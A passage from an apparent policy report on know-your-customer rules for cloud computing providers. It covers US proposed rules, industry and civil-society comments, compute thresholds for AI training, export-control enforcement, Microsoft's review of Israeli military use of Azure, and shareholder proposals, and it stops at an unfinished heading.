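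The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had supported the order's goal in 2021, now wanted the government to "revise or rescind" the order itself. It called KYC requirements costly, ineffective and especially burdensome for small businesses. NetChoice (2024), an association whose members include Amazon and Google, asked for a more risk-based approach and warned that the rule could favor foreign competitors. In the same filing, it criticized the government's dependence on Microsoft, citing recent security breaches at the company, and urged officials to buy from a wider range of suppliers. The large providers were competing with one another for government business while their associations opposed the same rule.

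| Provider or association | Date | What it supported | What it opposed | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2021 | A risk-based approach | Relying on providers to verify national identity | Attackers are sophisticated; existing measures meet the aim |
| Google Cloud | 2021 | A risk-based approach | New requirements under Order 13984 | Existing measures meet the aim |
| Microsoft | April 2024 | Targeted customer checks | Broad data collection | Much of the collection is burdensome and ineffective |
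| AWS | 2024 | A clearer rule | The draft as written | Customers would move to foreign providers or less secure machines of their own |
| BSA (members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM) | April 2024 | KYC for the most capable AI models; an easier exemption | Two-year records, annual certificates, AI reports by providers | Cost, privacy, foreign competition, lack of information about customers' work |
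| CCIA (members include Amazon and Google) | April 2024 | The exemption as the main method | Customer identification; the AI reports as drafted | Easy to evade, harmful to privacy, beyond Commerce's powers |
| Eleven associations | April 2024 | A stronger exemption; a separate rule for AI reports | Emphasis on customer identification | Ineffective, and damaging to trust in US providers |

### How the abuse-deterrence exemption would work

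The exemption that nearly all these groups preferred goes back to President Trump's Order 13984, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to exempt a provider that "complies with security best practices to otherwise deter abuse". In the 2021 comments, many respondents hoped Commerce would publish such practices so that companies could follow them and avoid the cost of identity checks. Others opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the order's purpose. NSTAC backed the exemption in 2023, and Commerce included a procedure for granting it in the 2024 proposed rule.

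A provider would begin by setting up what Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, based on red flags, meaning patterns or events that suggest malicious activity. The provider would first decide which red flags matter for its own products, based on how customers open and use accounts and on past attacks. Examples might include a new customer whose identity details look false, a sudden change in an account's activity, or a warning from the police or a victim.

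The provider would then need reasonable procedures to detect and respond to those red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed possible responses, from watching the account or contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying the police. The provider could decide that no response was needed. It would have to update the program as threats changed, train staff where necessary and supervise its resellers. Its board, a board committee or a senior manager would have to approve the program and stay involved in running it.

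Next the provider would send the Secretary of Commerce a written description of the program. The Secretary would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. The Secretary would consider whether the program suited the size and nature of the business, how well it could detect and deter abuse, and how effectively the provider oversaw resellers. Voluntary help with police investigations would count in a provider's favor, as would membership in a consortium of providers that analyzes signs of abuse without exposing customers' private data.

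An exempt provider would no longer have to run a customer identification program or certify it each year. It could presumably keep opening accounts with an email address and a credit card, as long as its program against abuse stayed good enough. One paragraph of the draft included Commerce's compliance assessments in the exemption, but another left them out. The provider would still have to report foreign AI training. A provider could also seek an exemption for a particular type of account or a particular foreign reseller.

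Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time. Each year the provider would notify Commerce of updates to its program, so that officials could judge whether the exemption was still justified. The provider would also have to report any significant change.

Under the exemption, a provider's KYC duty would therefore be mostly to monitor accounts instead of verifying who holds them. Monitoring may well be better for stopping an attack in progress, but it is a poor substitute for verification when investigators need to identify an account holder after an attack.

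### Does the exemption favor firms with large security teams?

On the whole, the exemption probably favors large providers. The eleven associations wrote that their members were in many cases already doing the kind of work that could earn an exemption, such as analyzing customers' behavior for risk and stopping suspicious activity. CCIA made the same claim about "leading" providers. A hyperscaler could describe its existing program to Commerce and ask for approval. If Commerce agreed, the hyperscaler would avoid the identity checks while a smaller competitor had to build them.

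NSTAC also found that small and mid-size providers sometimes lack protection against even common forms of abuse, because of the cost and because there is no shared understanding of which tools work. Some detection tools are not for sale, so a company may have to build its own. The committee heard that smaller firms hesitate to search their networks for attackers, partly because finding a problem can create legal liability.

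Commerce tried to limit the disadvantage. A provider's program would only have to suit its size and complexity, so a host with a thousand customers would not need a system like Amazon's. The consortium was supposed to give smaller providers tools and expertise, but Commerce did not specify in the draft who would set it up or pay for it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, took up the idea of a consortium as a route to exemption in *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025), but the rule had already stalled by then.

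Despite these advantages, CCIA criticized the exemption, mostly for its procedure. The draft set no deadline for the Secretary's decision and gave little guidance on how to apply. It provided no notice before revocation, no appeal, and no grace period for a company whose application failed. CCIA predicted that many companies would give up on the exemption and spend their money on identification programs that it considered ineffective.

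This is a reasonable business objection. Suppose a provider spent a year improving its detection systems and won an exemption, and a new Secretary then revoked it. The provider would need a complete identification program immediately, because the rule has no transition period. A cautious company would build both systems, so the exemption would save it nothing. Large firms can afford both more easily than small ones, but they still don't want to pay for both.

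BSA proposed that providers meeting recognized standards, such as those for international cybersecurity certificates, qualify for the exemption automatically instead of applying. Commerce could check their compliance when it chose to. If Commerce insisted on applications, BSA wanted a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal. It also wanted providers to be exempt while they waited for a decision. Without a deadline, a company could have been exempt from identity checks for years just by applying.

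Better procedures would also help small applicants, perhaps more than large ones, because a small firm can't keep lawyers in Washington to find out what officials want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) made requests similar to BSA's from outside the industry: time for good-faith efforts, a stated minimum for each program, and due process before revocation. A company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have preferred vague criteria that favored firms with good connections.

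Automatic approval by certificate would be quick and predictable, but its effect on competition is less clear and would depend on which certificates Commerce accepted. Large providers usually hold such certificates already because corporate customers demand them, while a small host might have to pay for audits it would otherwise skip.

### California's SB 1047

California nearly enacted a narrower version of customer checks in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would mainly have required developers of very large AI models to write safety plans and guard against catastrophic harm. One section would have required companies that operate computing clusters to check their customers. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

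The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines that could train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The duties would apply when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A cluster of the minimum size would need about twelve days (10^6 seconds) to perform that many operations at its theoretical maximum, and real machines run well below that. Only a few customers in the world rent on that scale.

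Before such a rental, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the check each time a customer came back for that much computing power, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's AI work promptly. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill treated American and foreign customers the same.

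These duties were much closer in scope than the federal draft to Microsoft's 2023 proposal and to the targeted checks BSA had endorsed in April 2024. The bill was therefore a better test of whether large providers would accept customer checks limited to the most powerful AI. But it was also controversial for other reasons, which made providers' positions on the bill a poor guide to their views on the checks.

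Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The public dispute was mostly about developers' duties and liability, the effect on open models, and whether a state should regulate frontier AI when Congress could. A cloud company could object to the bill on all of these grounds and still be willing to identify its largest customers. Google's opposition is especially hard to interpret because the company both develops large models and rents out computing power. Its opposition is therefore weak evidence of its view on the bill's duties for computing clusters.

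Some of the providers' objections to the federal rule would also apply to those duties. An operator can record a customer's stated purpose but often can't tell whether it is true, and BSA had complained to Commerce about this lack of information. The seven-year retention period would also have been far longer than the 90 days BSA wanted. The warning about foreign competitors is weaker here, because a customer spending over $100 million on training already negotiates a contract and expects to identify itself.

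When Newsom vetoed the bill, he criticized it for regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that a smaller model used in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous. He did not object specifically to the identity checks.

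## What is the public case for verifying cloud customers, and how strong is it?

Checking who rents computing power can serve the public, but how much it helps depends on the problem the government wants to solve. The case is strongest for export controls, because those rules depend on who the customer is and who owns it. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since attackers can use someone else's identity. For detecting large AI training runs, a customer's name matters less than a report of how much computing power the customer used.

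The motives of a rule's supporters do not show how much good it does. A rule can protect people even if the companies that support it profit from it, and a company can sincerely support a rule that does little good.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Five months after Microsoft proposed KY3C, Egan and Heim (2023) published a fuller version of the idea. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the Commerce Department make cloud companies verify any customer that rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. Neither researcher worked for a cloud company; Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

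The government would first work with industry to set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's rented chips can perform. A provider can calculate this total from its bills, because customers pay by the chip-hour and the provider knows how fast each chip runs. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as better algorithms achieved more with less computation, or raise it if society got better at managing the risks.

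Most customers would never come near the threshold, and most of the rest would sign contracts that clearly exceed it. For the remaining customers, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

The checks would be stricter than the 2024 proposed rule. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It would also record the dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and owners, details that Commerce later left out of its draft. It would compare the information with government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose and keep records of whom it had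 accepted or refused.

Providers would report to the government only those large customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as companies under US sanctions, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, or companies with no clear source of funding. A request for far more computing power than the leading models needed could also trigger a report. A new unit in the Commerce Department could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

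Egan and Heim also wanted real penalties, citing banking history. US regulators barely enforced banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. They saw Microsoft's support as useful goodwill, but warned that officials would know much less than the companies they supervised. They said officials would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

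Some later proposals are more ambitious. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for governments or an international body to require customer checks above set thresholds, inspect providers' records and deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. It presents this as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance. Egan and Heim described a more mixed record for financial KYC, with criminals still hiding behind shell companies and splitting up payments to stay below reporting limits.

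### Why they preferred it to wider chip bans

In 2023, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud. Some members of Congress wanted to ban the rentals too. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to drive customers away from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere.

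They argued that a government can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't recall it and has little control over who buys it next. A buyer can also combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access. The government could therefore begin by barring only companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements, and extend the restriction if new models turned out to be dangerous.

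This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. The precision depends on the provider knowing who the customer is, so a company that signs up under a false name escapes the control altogether. Switching off access also stops only future use, so the provider can't take back a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded.

Egan and Heim admitted several other limits. Some models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks need little computing power and would fall below any reasonable threshold. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services that prevent them from seeing what a customer is doing. If the United States acted alone, customers who cared about privacy might move to countries with looser rules.

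### Stopping attacks from rented servers

An attacker may need only one cheap server for a few hours, so Egan and Heim's threshold would not address the government's original concern. To catch such attackers, providers have to check ordinary customers, as Commerce proposed in 2024.

The Institute for Security and Technology told Commerce that identity checks might prove "of limited value" against this kind of abuse. Attackers could recruit an American to open the account, or invent an American customer and sign up from a US network address. Either method would avoid the extra checks on foreigners, and officials might wrongly believe the rule was working. The think tank expected the checks to be at most an inconvenience for skilled government hackers.

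An identity check also fails when an attacker takes over a genuine customer's account, because the attacker is using an account the provider has already verified. If an attacker signs up with a stolen identity, the provider's records lead investigators to the victim, and if the attacker buys access through a reseller, they lead to the reseller, unless it has checked its own customers.

The records can still help investigators. An attacker who gives a false name also leaves a payment method, a telephone number and the network addresses used to log in, which investigators can compare across accounts. Less skilled criminals may give up if they have to obtain a convincing identity for every server. But NSTAC had found no rigorous study of the tradeoffs, so it is unclear how many attacks verification would prevent.

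The Institute for Security and Technology wanted Commerce to reverse its priorities by making security programs the normal route and customer identification the alternative. It thought providers in allied countries might voluntarily join a good consortium against abuse, which would extend the benefit beyond American companies.

### Enforcing export controls

For export controls, a customer's identity and ownership can decide whether a sale is legal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another listed country. If a Singapore company with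 a Chinese parent rents a large cluster in Malaysia, the provider has to find the parent, which a check of the Singapore company's name and address would miss.

Front companies are the main difficulty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), published two months before the rule, assesses ten ways to verify that companies obey chip controls. Four concern who gets computing power and what they use it for.

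| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC | Owners and links to restricted companies | Medium | Company records may be incomplete, and the check happens only before the sale |
| Audits of KYC | Whether the seller did its checks properly | Medium | Sellers may fail to report customers who need a check |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Whether the purpose is plausible | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
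| Audits of computing power supplied | Total use by each customer | Medium | Customers can spread work over several providers |

A medium rating means the method gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent could evade it. A low rating means an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, not test results. They discuss enhanced KYC mainly for chip sellers, but a cloud provider would face the same problem of hidden ownership.

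All three methods that Avellar and Grunewald rated high, including surprise requests to return a particular chip, check where chips are. Location is not enough for rented chips, because a banned customer in Beijing can use a chip every day without it ever leaving an approved data center in Malaysia. To police remote access, the government therefore has to rely on methods that Avellar and Grunewald consider weaker.

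Those methods are still worth using. Few customers rent enough advanced chips to matter, so a provider can spend days tracing each one's owners and asking who pays the bill. Setting up a convincing front company takes time and money, and each additional check increases the chance that the people behind it will make a mistake. But a determined buyer will prepare for the checks. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors after shipping the real ones to China.

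The government also has to check that cloud providers verify their customers. Avellar and Grunewald proposed independent auditors for this because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, but the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

### Detecting large training runs

Cloud providers almost always know which companies are training frontier models on their chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, estimated the chips and money needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, which was the reporting threshold in President Biden's AI order. An Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40 percent of its maximum speed, so a developer would need about 48,000 of them for 60 days. At $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $350 million.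 Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organizations training on that scale, and providers often build clusters specially for such customers.

A provider would therefore learn little from an identity check. The public would benefit from the provider sharing the information with the government. Heim and Egan made a similar point in reply to the objection that KYC would duplicate existing practice. They argued that some companies do only what the law requires, and that a common rule would give officials consistent reports.

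A provider can also often tell training from ordinary use of a finished model without reading the customer's data. During training, thousands of chips in one cluster exchange large amounts of data in a regular pattern, with little traffic outside the cluster. A finished model sends a steady stream of answers to many users, and its traffic usually falls at night. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, concluded that providers could probably identify large training runs and measure the computing power they used, mostly from information they already have. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't find out what data the model was trained on or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

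Heim and colleagues wanted the duty to cover American customers, whom Commerce left out of its reporting proposal, as well as companies that train models on their own machines. A model's abilities matter more for public safety than who owns the data center, but without this broader coverage Google could train a model in its own data centers without a report, while a foreign startup that rented the same chips would be reported to the government.

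A customer could divide a project among several providers to keep each part below the threshold. This is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because training works best when all the chips are in one cluster with very fast connections. Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare lists of customers close to the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. Competitors who share customer information can violate antitrust law, so the government would have to tell them what is allowed. Providers would also report every six months how much computing power they had supplied to each region, which might show a sudden rise in smaller rentals.

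The threshold has become less reliable since 2023. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, used 90 to 99 percent of the total computing power. Developers now gain more from later stages and from using one model to teach another, and regulations often don't count that work.

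Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A rule with that threshold would have missed them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

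The government could lower the threshold, for example to 10^25 operations. By Heim and Egan's 2023 figures, a run of that size would take about 4,800 chips for 60 days and cost $35 million, which is still far beyond an ordinary user. But the rule would then cover many more projects. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI has also found that any fixed threshold will cover more models as spending on AI grows, which is a reason to raise it over time. However, better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it. Regular reviews can balance these concerns for a while, but they can't make computing power a reliable measure of danger.

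### Privacy and government access to data

Civil society groups objected mainly to the 2024 proposed rule, which covered ordinary customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights organization, supported the government's aim of stopping foreign attackers but thought the rule would put innocent people at risk. It expected providers to demand passports or green cards from Americans, because foreigners can also get a US driver's license, and it expected many to keep copies to show auditors. The draft did not require such documents from Americans, but a cautious company might well have asked for them. The group wanted Commerce to specify what evidence was acceptable and make providers destroy it promptly after the check, which would have removed much of the risk with little loss to investigators.

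The group considered two years of record-keeping on foreigners disproportionate, since nearly all of them would be innocent. Like BSA, it warned that the records would attract hackers.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also warns that governments are likely to order providers with large stores of personal data to hand it over. The initiative feared for civil society organizations and marginalized people around the world. A dissident group that rents an American server to publish outside its own government's reach, for example, would have to give a name, an address and payment details. The initiative's members include Microsoft and Google as well as human rights groups, so its view isn't fully independent of the industry, but the danger to dissidents is real.

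Both organizations agreed with the trade associations that reports on foreign AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology added that general emergency powers can't override such a specific law, and that officials could already get customer records with a subpoena, court order or warrant. Those tools work when officials have a suspect, but they don't help officials discover training runs they have never heard of, which was the purpose of the reports. If the government wants routine reports, the safest solution is for Congress to authorize them.

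The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected, as CCIA did, to the rule's effect on Americans, and argued that police could already get what they needed with warrants. But Commerce had complained that records weren't being kept, and police can't use a warrant to get records that don't exist. The group also claimed that providers would have to notify the police without a judge's approval, but the draft only counted voluntary help in favor of a provider that applied for an exemption. That could still encourage companies to share too much.

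Egan and Heim's best reply to the privacy objections is that their scheme has a high threshold. A journalist, student or small business renting a few chips would never reach it. The customers who did would mostly be companies that spend tens of millions of dollars and already give their banks much of the same information about their owners. These companies' main privacy interest is in trade secrets, and the scheme would not require providers to inspect their code or data.

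The threshold would not remove the conflict with the Stored Communications Act if providers had to report large customers' records, because those records have legal protection too. Verifying owners may also be harder than Egan and Heim expected. They hoped to rely on a new federal duty for companies to disclose their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

A high threshold protects ordinary users, but it also exempts the attackers who hide among them. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the government's older plan, so that every infrastructure customer would get a light check and only the largest would face a full investigation. The light check would raise the same privacy objections in a milder form, and it would be easier to pass under someone else's name than the full investigation.

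## How well do the largest providers already know their customers?

The largest providers usually know who pays them, but they often don't know who is using their machines or what for. They know most about their biggest customers, who sign contracts and deal with sales staff. They know much less about people who sign up online, and may know nothing about people who buy through a reseller. One possible explanation for the providers' support for a verification rule, that they already do most of what it would require, is only partly true.

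### Opening an account

To open an AWS account, a person enters an email address, contact details and a valid payment method, and then types in a code that AWS sends to their phone. The code proves only that the person can use that phone, although AWS's instructions for new customers put this step under the heading "Identity verification". The payment step is a stronger check, because a bank has normally verified the cardholder's identity, but it fails if the card is stolen.

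New customers also choose between a personal and a business account. According to AWS, the two differ only in the information required for billing, so choosing a business account doesn't show that the business exists. AWS doesn't ordinarily ask new customers for a passport, a company registration or the names of a company's owners.

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud both rely mainly on a payment card to check self-service customers. This fits what respondents told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2021.

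The hyperscalers lose money when a customer runs up a large bill on a stolen card, so they screen new accounts for fraud, as Smith told the Senate in 2023. They also limit how many AI chips a new account can rent, often to none, until the customer asks for more, which gives staff a chance to ask what the chips are for. But a fraud check mainly establishes whether a customer will pay, so it can miss a hostile government's hackers if they pay their bills. Providers also have no financial reason to find out who owns 30 percent of a customer that pays reliably.

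### Identity checks in India

AWS already runs formal identity checks on customers in India. Regulations from the country's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, require AWS to collect and validate customers' identity information before giving them access. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* describes the procedure, which applies to anyone with an Indian contact or billing address.

The customer first states the main purpose of the account and the type of owner. A company must also name a director or another senior manager. The customer then submits an official document. Individuals can use a tax card, a voter card or a driving license, and businesses can use a tax card or a certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name matches the one on the account. New customers can't use AWS services until they pass, and existing customers must pass to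 keep access. A customer who later changes the name or address may have to repeat the check.

AWS told the Commerce Department in 2024 that the proposed US rule could undermine security. Yet its check in India is stricter in some ways than the US draft, which would not have required providers to ask ordinary customers about their purpose or to check domestic customers' documents. AWS can evidently verify identities on a large scale when a government requires it.

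The Indian system would still cover only part of the work under the US rule. AWS accepts four kinds of document there, all issued by one government, which has official websites for checking them. Under the 2024 proposed rule, AWS would have to verify customers from nearly every country. The Indian procedure also covers a company's manager, while the US draft focused on owners. If a Canadian held 30 percent of an Indian company, AWS could approve the company without learning the Canadian's name.

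In its general sign-up instructions, AWS mentions additional verification only for accounts based in India. It therefore seems to have built the verification system because Indian law required it, and does not seem to have voluntarily adopted it elsewhere.

### Customers behind intermediaries

US sanctions law already bars American providers from serving certain customers, including people and companies on the Treasury Department's lists. The largest providers therefore compare customers' names and addresses with those lists, but this works only if they have the real customer's name. In 2023 Microsoft paid the Treasury about $3 million to settle apparent sanctions violations that happened partly because it lacked complete information about its resellers' final customers.

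Reuters found a similar gap in cloud services in August 2024. Its reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and identified at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services (VOA carried the report as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). Four of the organizations named AWS as the provider but used Chinese intermediaries.

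Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. The university bought the account through Yunda Technology. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the money would rent eight H100s for about a month. That is far too little computing power to train a leading model, and such a small purchase is unlikely to attract attention at a company of Amazon's size.

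Renting the chips was still legal at the time. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether AWS knew about the university.

Under the 2024 proposed rule, Yunda would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, and AWS could have dealt with it only if Yunda ran its own identification program. Yunda, a Chinese intermediary, would then have had the university's name on file. AWS would have had to supervise Yunda's checks, which is different from checking its own customers.

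In another, much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips in all. A Chinese computing center won the contract in April 2024, and the next month the United States put the university on the Entity List. Reuters couldn't establish whose cloud the center used, so the case is not evidence against any American provider, but it illustrates how a middleman can hide a large customer.

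Microsoft's services appeared in the tenders too. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using a model, for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and another Chinese company supplied them. Microsoft had proposed eleven months earlier that companies should know who uses powerful models, at least in sensitive cases. Microsoft didn't answer Reuters' questions about the sale, so it is unclear whether it knew about the university.

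Amazon knew at least one of its Chinese customers well enough to name it in marketing. A post presented the customer, a gaming company, as a user of Claude, although Anthropic, which makes the AI model, does not allow its use within China. Amazon removed the post after Reuters asked about it. Two former executives also told Reuters that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, both in China and abroad.

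A provider can also identify the paying customer correctly and still serve someone else. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful content. The credentials belonged to genuine customers, so better identity documents at sign-up would not have helped Microsoft detect the misuse. It needed to notice unusual activity on the accounts.

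### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft also knew who its customer was in the most closely examined recent case. Israel's Ministry of Defense bought software, cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft, which described the relationship as a standard commercial one. Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

After press reports and employee complaints in early 2025, Microsoft reviewed how Israel's Ministry of Defense used its products and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what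 the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Less than three months later, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Azure. The unit, Unit 8200, handles signals intelligence and had a separate area within Azure, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The limits Microsoft had described in May don't explain why its reviewers missed the recordings, since these were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centers. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much of that belonged to the unit. Microsoft charges for storage by volume, so it must have known roughly how much data the ministry kept there, but it may not have known what the data was.

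Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, 2025, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

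The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft had made those commitments by contract and policy, and most customers would want it to keep them.

Microsoft could therefore act on ordinary business records, but only after a newspaper had told it what to look for. A customer identification program would have made no difference, because the ministry had never hidden its identity. To discover the alleged surveillance earlier, Microsoft would have needed to ask harder questions about what the storage was for, or its staff would have needed to report what they knew.

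Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more about the ministry's use of the company's systems than headquarters did. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about that use. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026. The following month, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft would change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may learn things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell managers abroad, so a provider with offices in dozens of countries can have information about a customer without being able to act on it.

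The inquiry closed in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises a better review of national security contracts before the company signs them, and new ways for employees to report concerns. The advance review comes closest to KYC, since it would examine a customer's purpose as well as its name. Microsoft gave no deadlines and few details. Refusing a customer achieves little if it can take the same work to another provider, and Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, which The Decoder identified as AWS.

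A second dispute arose in 2026 over US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance, while some of its employees have filed internal reports raising that concern, according to IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice organization. Again, nobody disputes who the customer is, but Microsoft has stated only what it believes the customer does.

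### Shareholder requests for a review

Some shareholders have asked Amazon and Microsoft to examine how well they check their customers. At Amazon, the request dates back at least to Open MIC's *Customer Due Diligence* (2020), which asked for an independent report on whether customers' use of Amazon's surveillance products or cloud services contributes to human rights violations. A similar proposal received 34.20 percent of the vote in 2023, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of investors, many of them religious organizations.

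In 2024 support fell to 16.79 percent, according to PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because investor groups count votes differently. ICCR, for instance, left the founders' shares out of its 2025 figures, which raises the percentages. The 2024 proposal's supporters complained that Amazon did not mention customer due diligence in its public documents.

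Amazon has generally replied that it already deals with such concerns. In response to a 2022 shareholder proposal, it said that every AWS customer must accept a policy against illegal or fraudulent use, and that AWS will suspend or end a customer's access if it determines that they are breaking the policy. Accepting the policy is only a promise by the customer, and Amazon's response didn't explain how it would detect violations. Amazon's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) objected more broadly to shareholder proposals, saying that many repeat earlier ones, ignore what the company has already done and cost more than they are worth.

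The request then disappeared from the ballot. ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025) lists nothing on customer due diligence. Support in 2024 may have been too low for the request to return, because a proposal that shareholders have voted on three times now needs 25 percent, according to Grogan-Fenn's *Resolution Rejections* (2026). Grogan-Fenn also reported that Amazon planned to exclude at least seven proposals on various subjects in 2026, after the US securities regulator stopped ruling on most such exclusions.

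In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders voted on a proposal requesting a report on how effectively the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The proposal received 26.34 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. All six shareholder proposals at the meeting failed, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). GeekWire reported that the board had recommended voting against all six, and that two firms that advise investors disagreed about this one, with Institutional Shareholder Services supporting it and Glass Lewis opposing it.

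Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the request again on December 8, 2026. The investors behind this proposal together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions. The investors also overstate Microsoft's findings. According to them, Microsoft confirmed that mass surveillance data was stored on its cloud, but Microsoft confirmed only parts of the reporting and never looked at the data.

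These votes are weak evidence about identity checks, because the proposals concern human rights and their main examples are government bodies whose identities are well known. Some shareholders probably voted on their view of the war in Gaza. For example, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League campaigned against the Microsoft proposal by linking it to the movement to boycott Israel. The votes do show that a substantial minority of shareholders were not satisfied with the companies' assurances about how customers use their services. Both companies could have responded by publishing an assessment of how well their checks work.

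### Which duties would be new

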